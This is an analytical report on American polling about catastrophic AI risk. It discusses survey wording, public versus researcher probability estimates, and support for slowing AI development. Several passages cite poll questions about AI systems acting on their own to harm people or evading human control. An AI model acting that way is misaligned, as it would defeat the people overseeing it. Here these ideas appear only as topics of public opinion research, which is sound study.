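# Does the public underweight catastrophic AI risk? What the polls show

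## What would it mean for the public to underweight catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The danger could come from AI systems acting on their own against people, or from people using AI to do harm on a vast scale. Pollsters have asked Americans about versions of this risk since at least 2023, and respondents sound alarmed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. Most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use the models to harm others. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an Associated Press-NORC Center poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it is extremely or very important for the government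 to keep AI under human control.

Few people choose AI when they have to pick between issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's early-summer poll, in which 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their two top issues. The headline attributes this gap to indifference. That may be right, but voters could also care about AI and still use their two answers for more immediate problems, such as rent or a sick parent. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know what each question measured and how much attention the risk deserves.

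### Belief, concern, salience and political priority

Belief is how likely a person thinks an outcome is. Concern is how worried she says she is about it when asked. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting, and political priority is how high she ranks it against other issues when she judges a government or votes.

The literature does not always separate salience from priority. Two political scientists writing for Good Authority (2024) describe an issue as salient once many people begin to attach greater importance to it. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, points out that voting scholars first used the word for the importance voters attach to an issue when they evaluate candidates. The distinction matters for AI because a danger can be important to someone who rarely thinks of it unprompted.

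Ruth, an invented survey respondent, is a nurse who rents her apartment. She puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 5% and says she is very worried about it. But she can go for weeks without thinking about it, and when asked for the country's biggest problem, she says rent. When she votes, rent matters most to her, then health care, and AI ranks around sixth. Ruth therefore scores fairly high on belief and concern and low on salience and priority, without contradicting herself. Conversely, a man who puts the chance at one in ten thousand may lie awake over it and vote on nothing else.

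### What each kind of question can pick up

In an agree-disagree question, respondents accept or reject a statement. Their answers show whether the claim sounds right to them, but little about how strongly they believe it. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, probably also inflates the share who agree. *Writing Survey Questions*, a Pew Research Center methods guide, reports that less educated and less informed respondents are more likely to agree this way, especially when an interviewer is present. Pew prefers to have respondents choose between two alternative statements.

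A question about whether AI *could* cause a catastrophe doesn't measure how likely people think one is. In May 2023, 61% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilization, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can agree with that, and so can someone who puts it at 0.1%. Asking people to choose among several levels of risk gets closer to what they believe. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results of a Politico poll from September 2026 that did this: 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These options distinguish people who might all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, although nobody knows what percentage "moderate" stands for.

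In an importance rating, respondents judge each issue separately, so they don't have to choose between issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, against 84% for the economy. Pew's percentages for its sixteen issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. Good Authority objects that respondents can call everything very important, whereas psychologists find that people can think deeply about only a handful of issues at a time. A rating does show whether voters care about an issue at all, and AI's rank of eleventh is more informative than the 44% alone.

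A top-issue question lets people name only one or two issues, so each choice displaces another. This is about as close as a poll comes to measuring political priority, but it doesn't record concern about issues people rank lower. A voter who ranks AI sixth looks the same in the results as one who has never thought about it. An issue can also matter to many voters without being the most important one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that, in exit polling from the 2026 midterms, AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

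That result is also a reason to be careful with issue labels. CBS's earlier polling had linked doubts about data centers to their effects on the environment and resources, which are concerns unrelated to extinction. Similarly, a voter who picks "AI" from a list of issues may be thinking about her job. AI's share on a top-issue question is therefore closer to an upper limit on the priority people give to catastrophe than a measure of it.

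Open-ended questions, which respondents answer in their own words, are the best tool for measuring salience, and their results can differ a lot from those of questions that list options. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was one of five options, 58% chose it. Without the options, 35% volunteered it, and 43% named something that wasn't among the five. Whether a pollster lists AI as an option will therefore affect how many people choose it. People are also much more likely to volunteer a topic if earlier questions have dealt with it, so the end of a survey about AI is a poor place to ask which issues concern people most.

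The standard open-ended question is about the "most important problem" facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answer combines how important an issue is to a person with how much of a problem it is, meaning how far things are from what that person wants. In his account, people multiply the two and name the issue with the largest product. The objection applies strongly to AI. Suppose a hypothetical respondent, Ruth, gives AI 9 out of ten for importance but only 3 as a problem, because nothing terrible has happened yet. The product is 27. She gives rent 6 and 8, for a product of 48, so she answers "rent" even though she rates AI the more important issue. If rents fell until they scored 4 as a problem, their product would drop to 24 and Ruth's answer would switch to AI, even though her view of AI hadn't changed.

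Wlezien checked part of this against Gallup's records. Between 1973 and 2000, Americans named the economy more often when leading economic indicators weakened, as his account predicts. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that changing the word "problem" to "issue" makes little difference. On questions like these, respondents are therefore less likely to name a future danger than a present one. They may still name AI, because a voter can think that present AI policy is already wrong, and Wlezien's scheme counts that as a problem too.

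None of these questions measures how people vote. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested importance questions from the 1979 pilot and the 1980 wave of the National Election Study, an academic survey of American voters. They expected the issues people called important to carry more weight in their choice of candidate, but found no sign that they did. Later tests have given mixed results. Even if AI's importance ratings rose steeply, the issue might not affect how people vote.

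### Underweight compared with what?

To underweight a risk is to give it less weight than it deserves. Polls don't measure how much weight a risk deserves, so judging that requires a separate standard. There are at least three, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

Ruth may underweight the risk by giving it a lower probability than people who have studied the question do. This standard is external to her, and it is unreliable because those people disagree so widely. Some of them would find her 5% too low and others would find it absurdly high.

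She may also feel less concern than her own probability implies. No expert comes into this. Ruth supplies the 5% herself, the world has about 8.3 billion people, and the rest is multiplication:

$$0.05 \times 8.3\ \text{billion} = 415\ \text{million expected deaths}$$

An expected number of deaths is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Here there is a 95% chance that nobody dies of this cause and a 5% chance that everybody does. The same calculation gives 83 million expected deaths for a 1% chance and 8.3 million for a 0.1% chance. If Ruth sincerely believed the 5% figure and told the interviewer that it didn't much worry her, the two answers would be hard to reconcile. She might care little about strangers, but she would die too if the catastrophe came in her lifetime.

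The sum takes her 5% literally, which is generous. People often give a small round number when they mean "I can't rule it out", and if what Ruth really holds is nearer 0.5%, the total falls to 41.5 million. The sum also gives a death thirty years from now the same weight as a death tomorrow. Discount future deaths at 3% a year, and a catastrophe thirty years off counts for about 171 million. (One could push the figure the other way, since it leaves out everyone who would never be born.)

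For politics, the most important assumption is that political action helps, because a vote should depend on how much of the risk government can remove. If a slowdown in AI development cut the risk from Ruth's 5% to 4%, it would save 83 million lives in expectation. If it made no difference, it would save none, and she could reasonably vote on rent instead. Some people clearly doubt that they can make a difference. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, brings up *The Terminator* and then says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." It is also unclear whom a worried voter should support. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

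The remaining possibility is that a voter gives the risk less political attention than her own concern warrants. Priorities are relative, so this has to be judged against her other worries. Fox News (2026) found in March 2026 that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, but nine other items on its list drew more concern, from inflation at 86% down to gun violence at 69%. A voter whose concerns follow that order and who leaves AI out of her top two issues is being consistent. She would be underweighting the risk in this sense only if an AI catastrophe worried her more than inflation did and she still ranked inflation above it. AI's low share on top-issue questions is therefore relevant to this kind of underweighting only when we also know what else people worry about, and it is not evidence that the probabilities they assign to catastrophe are too low.

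### Three readings of the polls

One argument that the public underweights the risk is that even a small chance of human extinction matters more than most election issues, so a country where 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues is focused on the wrong things. Majority agreement with alarming statements is weak evidence against this, because agreeing with a statement takes little effort. The argument assumes that the true risk is more than negligible and that governments can reduce it. Someone who doubts either assumption can accept all the polling and still reject the conclusion.

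Another reading is that people believe in the risk but don't prioritize it. Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's impact in their own lives, and that opinion can move quickly after that. He compares this to the end of Roe v. Wade, when polls beforehand gave little hint of how badly it would hurt Republicans. If he is right, telling people that AI is dangerous would change little, since they already think so. This reading assumes people believe what they tell pollsters, but a voter who ticks "likely" for human extinction may not hold that belief in a way that could guide her vote.

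The third reading is that the public overweights the risk or has no settled view of it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in 2023 that AI offers far more to cheer than to fear, that new technologies have provoked similar fears for centuries, and that science fiction has made the fear of AI worse. If so, people who say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are mistaken. But earlier false alarms are only a rough guide, because AI may be more dangerous than the technologies that set them off.

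The case for "no settled view" rests on answers that don't fit together. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) describes a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 61% of adults thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample called both likely. Some of them may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". Others may have given non-attitudes, which are answers made up on the spot by people who had no opinion before the question. Someone with no opinion can hardly be said to overweight or underweight the risk.

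## How likely do people think an AI catastrophe is, and do experts think it likelier?

In polls taken since 2023, the share of Americans who expect or fear that AI will end humanity has ranged from 9% to 73%. Opinion shifted over those years, but most of the spread comes from how the questions were worded, so any comparison between the public and AI researchers has to account for wording first.

### What Americans told pollsters, 2023 to 2026

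In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely each of nine things was to end the human race. For AI, 44% answered at least somewhat likely and 10% answered impossible. The question set no deadline. A month later, 61% of the 4,415 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed with a softer claim, that AI could threaten civilization. Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) reports that 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* includes the word "could" in the story but not in the headline.

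YouGov has also asked repeatedly how concerned people are about the possibility of AI ending the human race. This question measures concern rather than belief, but it is the best guide to change over time. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and the figure stayed about the same when YouGov reworked the questionnaire. It was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 37% in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and 43% again three months later in a poll of 1,112 citizens (YouGov, 2025). Concern about extinction therefore changed little overall during more than two years of rapid progress in AI. Since then, it has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned was 42% in 2023 and 61% in the newest figures, while the share of conservatives was 45% and then 44%.

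By October 2025, 53% of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's report on Yahoo/YouGov (2025), a poll of 1,770 adults with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Two polls from around the start of June 2026 found much lower figures. In the survey by The Argument, 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely. YouGov (2026) asked whether people agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Respondents weren't told that the claim came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning of extinction. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed.

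In Politico's September 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That figure is the sum of the top three levels of risk reported by The Blaze. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The parties differed less than they do on most issues, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

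At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The interviews began on September 13, the day after Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published a call to slow AI development. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned, warning that the technology could kill everyone. Some of this concern may fade with the news that prompted it.

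### Why the figures are so far apart

Questions about what AI "could" do are easy to agree with, especially when they bundle several dangers together. In a September 2025 survey of 2,000 adults commissioned by the campaign group Demand Progress, 63% answered yes when asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years (Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). The examples in the question ranged from nuclear weapons to blackmailing users, so a respondent who expects only a few blackmail attempts should also say yes.

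Conditional questions raise a different problem, because the answers aren't forecasts on their own. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think it very likely that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. To get a forecast, we also need to know how likely respondents think it is that safeguards will be missing. If a respondent sees an 80% chance of harm without safeguards and a 25% chance that companies omit them, her forecast is 20% plus any risk she thinks remains with safeguards in place. The poll result doesn't distinguish her from someone who expects no safeguards at all.

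The time period in the question affects answers even more. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 US adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. For both periods, most answered "not at all likely" or slightly likely, and "not at all likely" was the most common answer. YouGov's 44%, from the same month, came from a question with no time limit.

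Someone can give all of these answers without changing her mind. If she thinks AI has the same chance *p* of wiping out humanity every year, the chance that it does so within *T* years is

$$P(T) = 1-(1-p)^T$$

A constant yearly risk of 0.5% compounds to about 5% over ten years, 22% over fifty and 92% over five hundred. Few respondents do this calculation, and a constant yearly risk is a crude assumption, but asking about "someday" encourages people to think about a very long period. The answer scales probably also explain some of the gap. Someone with a small but real fear could choose "slightly likely" on the Rethink Priorities scale and be left out of that poll's 22%. On YouGov's scale, the same person may have chosen "somewhat likely" to mean much the same thing and been counted in the headline figure.

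Concern is a less precise measure than either. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents might take a question about concern to be asking how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Answers about concern and likelihood can therefore differ. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% and 46%. Anxiety in daily life is lower still. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot.

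None of this fully accounts for the drop from 53% in October 2025 to 27% in June 2026, since both questions were about likelihood. Chance might produce a gap of about 4 points between samples of these sizes, but this gap was 26 points. The Yahoo poll covered all adults and the later one only registered voters, but that difference can't explain the gap either. In Demand Progress's sample, 85% of adults were registered. If 27% of them expected extinction and every unregistered adult did too, the total would still be 38%. The share expecting extinction could have halved in seven months, but nothing in YouGov's series on concern suggests swings that large.

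More probably, many people take "destroy humanity" to cover more than extinction. Jerry Hildenbrand, the Android Central columnist who wrote up the Yahoo poll, says he would have answered mostly as the majority did, for example, but he describes a society ruined by scams and fabricated content, where sensible people seem like cranks, rather than human extinction. The Yahoo respondents also used "likely" freely. They rated five statements about AI's future, including that it would help cure cancer, and a majority called each one likely, from 53% for destroying humanity to 64% for the top-rated statement. The 27% is therefore the better guide to how many people expect extinction, although it comes from one poll, which also didn't define "likely" as a numerical probability.

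### What a percentage would add

Even 27% is a share of people, not a probability, so the public's average estimate of the risk could be 5% or 40%. To find out, pollsters have to ask people for a numerical estimate, which they have rarely done with the general public.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the speaker, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was a 40–60% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This result is hard to generalize to the public because the attendees had chosen to come to a talk on that book, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

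After the talk, conversation and questions, which took about an hour, the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This suggests that a percentage from someone new to the question is more a first guess than a settled estimate.

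The answer options also distort the averages. The lowest was "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand is therefore counted at 250 times her real estimate. This hardly matters in a group whose mean is 50%, but in a national sample, where many people might think the chance is tiny, it could account for most of the average.

Letting people write in their own number avoids that problem, but it makes the choice of average important. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked for free-form percentages in its 2023 survey. As Kestin and Soares report, 1,321 researchers answered one version of the question, about future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. To see how both can be true, imagine ten researchers with these answers, in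 percent:

$$0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 5,\ 5,\ 10,\ 20,\ 40,\ 80$$

The ten researchers' median estimate is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the real survey. Eight of those 16.2 points come from the one researcher who answered 80%. Without her, the mean falls to 9.1% and the median stays at 5%. Unlike the median, the mean depends on how worried the most worried people are, so a few of them can raise it a lot. This is a flaw if they are careless and an advantage if they know something the others don't.

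Neither the mean nor the median is sensitive to differences among very low estimates. Suppose the two researchers who answered 1% had really meant one in a million. The mean would fall only from 16.2% to 16.0% and the median wouldn't change, but the expected deaths implied by each of their answers would fall from 83 million to 8,300.

Round-number answers also distort the mean. People mostly round small chances up, because they can't answer below zero, and some write 50% to mean that they have no idea. If a tenth of a sample does that, those answers alone contribute 5 percentage points to the mean, which is as high as the researchers' median.

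A similar gap between mean and median appears when people guess at each other's beliefs. Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% held the view themselves. Pollsters ask such questions to catch opinions that people hide, perhaps because they don't want to seem irrational. Some respondents may have played down their own fears, but they may also just have overestimated other people's, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

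### Putting the public beside the researchers

The 2023 researchers and the 2026 public can be compared only roughly because they answered different questions. In Politico's poll, 37% of adults chose one of the top two levels of risk and 63% chose one of the top three, so the median respondent chose "moderate". Whether that is higher than the researchers' median, a 5% chance of human extinction, depends on whether that respondent would call 5% moderate or small. Many people would call it small, though many others would call it moderate given the stakes.

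The means are a little easier to compare. If the 17% who said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity meant a 90% chance, they alone add 15.3 points to the public's mean, which is nearly the researchers' mean of 16.2%. The public's mean is therefore probably higher, unless most of that group was exaggerating. The earlier Rethink Priorities results look different, because most adults in 2023 thought extinction was at most slightly likely within 50 years, and a researcher who puts the chance at 5% might well have chosen "slightly" too.

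*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) allows a better comparison because it asked US registered voters and AI experts the same questions. Both groups rated 18 scenarios for likelihood and damage. Voters rated the scenarios as more likely and more damaging than experts did. They also thought existential risks were more likely than experts did, and the difference was nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Relative to the other risks, voters were especially worried about the damage from deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons.

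The study also suggests a possible reason voters and experts differ. Experts tended to treat the likelihoods of the various risks as more independent of each other, while voters commonly linked misuse to political and economic trouble, and those in turn to catastrophe. Each new scam or political deepfake is a reason to raise one's estimate of the worst outcomes if voters are right about these links, but is little evidence of those outcomes if experts are right.

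AI researchers are an imperfect standard because building AI systems is a different skill from forecasting their effects on the world. Kestin and Soares suggest that a good grasp of the technical difficulties might raise researchers' estimates, but that people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid working on it, which would lower the estimates. Soares campaigns on this issue, but the point about career choice is reasonable. The 5% median also dates from 2023, before several generations of far more capable models, so it is weak evidence of what researchers believe now. The survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so their median for extinction alone could be lower.

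### Is the public too frightened?

In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 44% of respondents called AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion and 36% of a worldwide inability to have children. Eighteen percent thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade, from any cause. People who answer like this don't seem to be weighing evidence. If any cinematic disaster would get roughly 25%, then only about 19 of AI's 44 points reflect anything particular to AI, and decades of films about murderous machines could account for many of those.

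Research on other technologies gives the argument more support. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reviews studies in which laypeople saw more danger than specialists did. In one, the public was more prone to a general dread of unfamiliar or abstract technological threats, while experts had a more detailed picture of where the risks were. On this view, any strange new technology would produce a gap like the one between voters and AI experts, and the gap should shrink as people learn more. Trust in AI executives may widen it. Landymore reports that only 26% of adults in Politico's poll thought the executives' warnings were a marketing stunt, so if the executives are exaggerating, most people aren't allowing for it.

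But the people who know AI best aren't the calmest, which they should be if unfamiliarity causes the fear. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In a YouGov poll about technology in general, 41% of Americans and 43% of those who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race. At the Harvard talk, people who already knew the arguments well started with estimates about as high as everyone else's.

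If younger people use AI more, age may explain part of the gap between users and non-users in the first comparison. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%), but they were also twice as likely to be concerned about human extinction in general. Even so, the figures don't suggest that familiarity with AI makes people less afraid of it.

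The idea that public fear of AI comes from films doesn't fit well with what people say they fear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. People who got their ideas from *The Terminator* would presumably worry more about autonomous AI. Even a belief that came from a film could be true, since whether AI systems could escape human control depends on the systems themselves.

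The public's ranking of threats is even harder to explain as AI panic. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. More people picked an asteroid strike than AI, even though impacts on that scale are many millions of years apart. If the researchers' 5% estimate for AI is right, these respondents ranked the two in the wrong order. Americans in 2023 may have overestimated AI's danger in absolute terms but underestimated it relative to asteroids, because they overestimated the chance of nearly every kind of catastrophe.

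If underweighting means giving catastrophe a lower probability than people who study AI do, the evidence suggests that the public as a whole does not underweight it. Voters rated existential risk as more likely than experts did when both were given the same scenarios, and the public's mean estimate in September 2026 was probably no lower than the researchers' in 2023. A minority is more likely to underweight the risk, mainly the 22% who told Politico's pollster that it was very small or nonexistent, though some of them may have had 5% in mind. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, nearly everyone underweights the risk, including most AI researchers.

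## Do majorities want the risk made a priority and AI development slowed?

In 2023, majorities agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2026 majorities think AI is developing too fast. Far fewer want to stop its development. Pollsters ask separately about what should be done, since people can expect a catastrophe and still want nothing done, perhaps because they think nothing would help. It is also unclear how much of the support for a slowdown comes from fear of catastrophe, as people could want a slowdown to protect their jobs or children.

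### The CAIS statement

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In its own poll at the start of June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 US adults, in random order, whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, then adjusted the results to match the population. The results were almost the same, with 59% agreeing and 26% disagreeing, and 58% in support and 22% opposed. Slightly more people were neutral on support (18%) than on agreement (12%). Acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes to survey questions, may have raised both agreement and support.

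A month later, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with the same sentence in a YouGov survey. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, paid for the survey and published the results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. AIPI wrote there that it meant to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act on catastrophic risk, so a high number suited its aims. The press release is also a bit careless, giving the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another.

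Still, the gap between 59% and 70% could come mostly from how each pollster treated people in the middle, rather than from the sponsor's interest. Among the Rethink Priorities respondents who took a side, 69% agreed. Rethink Priorities also has an interest in the issue, since it has used its results to suggest better ways of communicating AI risk.

The June poll is also one of the few in which the general public had to give a percentage. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%. Both are higher than the researchers' figures from the same year (5% and 16.2%), although the researchers answered a broader question with no deadline. But the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can sincerely agree with the CAIS statement, because a 1% chance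 of everyone dying still amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Agreement is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is.

Agreement also gives little indication of how much respondents would give up to prevent an AI catastrophe. "Alongside" could mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list, and respondents can agree without ranking anything else lower. Rethink Priorities itself warned that agreement might not carry over to policies that would make AI a comparable priority.

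In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 1,101 new respondents explained their answers in their own words. The researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed with the statement by theme, and a comment could count under more than one. The most common theme, at 36%, was that other problems matter more. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Of those who disagreed, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. One person in the latter group said Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. About 9% said that AI would stay under human control.

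More dissenters objected to the priority the statement gave AI than to the idea that AI could wipe people out. This is some evidence that disagreement is more about priority than about whether the risk is real, but it isn't strong. The statement mentions nuclear war and pandemics, which encourages people to compare, and the sample wasn't representative. Climate change came up often, and younger dissenters were more likely than older ones to say that other problems matter more (43% versus 28%). Rethink Priorities didn't sort the comments of people who agreed, many of whom simply repeated that AI was risky, so we know less about why the majority accepted the statement.

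No later national poll seems to have used the sentence. Kestin and Soares report that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. At their book talk in March 2026, 93% of the audience agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. Neither group represents the country, and the difference between them mostly shows how much the result depends on who is asked.

The nearest recent substitute is an item in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. 84% of respondents agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, while 7% disagreed. But the item combines two claims, so someone who doubts that the risk is serious but still wants Congress to address it has no good answer to choose.

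### How fast people want AI to develop

In the AP-NORC poll of September 24 to 28, 2026, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% too slow. The Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast".

Those interviews followed weeks of news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but a majority already thought AI was advancing too quickly before that news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February. Pew's other results differ from AP-NORC's, with only 19% content with the pace and 2% wanting more speed, but the difference may come from the 16% of Pew's respondents who weren't sure. AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its sample, so people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have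 told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. The two polls are therefore compatible with no change in opinion between February and September.

Over a longer period, the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast probably did rise. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain, which leaves just under half for "too fast". Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a share of 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026. The pollsters and questions differed, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

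People can complain that AI development is "too fast" without wanting anyone to intervene. Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults more directly about slowing it, in a poll that ended on September 20. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while 32% weren't sure or didn't answer. The majority for slowing is smaller than the majority for "too fast", and the difference seems to come more from indecision than from opposition.

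Very few people want to go further and stop AI completely, according to the September poll by CBS News and YouGov. Stronger measures can still look popular. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both. Those respondents may have been happy with either policy, or they may have understood both as general calls for caution. Respondents had also been told beforehand that critics warn of extreme risks.

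Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, likely voters compared three policies in pairs: a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research shows it would be safe, mandatory safety measures, and no regulation. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred safety measures to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

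At least 42% of the sample therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but didn't prefer it to guardrails. These answers are consistent, because a voter can rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. But quoting only the 63% or only the 21% would mislead people about the survey. The guardrails option mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, so the voters who chose it weren't necessarily dismissing catastrophe. Whether they took it seriously enough depends on whether such guardrails would work.

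### What happens when slowing has a cost

People can easily support a slowdown when the question mentions no downside, so several pollsters have tried asking about a trade-off. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll about how companies should develop AI. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. AIPI and Reuters/Ipsos asked their own versions of the question.

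| Poll | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance quickly despite errors | 77% to 23% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if development is slower | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Fox News) | Develop carefully to manage risks | Develop rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% to 20% |
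| AIPI, June 2026 (AIPI) | Review advanced models for serious risks before release | Avoid new review requirements and help US companies move quickly | 69% to 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (The Straits Times) | Develop AI safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |

The cautious option wins by a wide margin every time. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% supported slowing AI development when asked about it on its own, and 73% chose caution when it was set against international competition. One would expect the opposite if mentioning a rival made people think about the downsides of caution. Caution probably did better because hardly anyone wants to defend unsafe and irresponsible development, and the cautious option doesn't say that the US would fall behind. The second question also left only 4% undecided, compared with 32% on the first. If nobody changed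 sides, people who were undecided only on the first question split roughly two to one in favor of safety.

Gallup's version does include a downside, slower development, but that is a benefit to the roughly two-thirds of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. A proper test would make people give up something they want, such as a US lead in AI. In the same survey, 79% said it is important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep the rules even if AI develops more slowly, at least 59% gave both answers.

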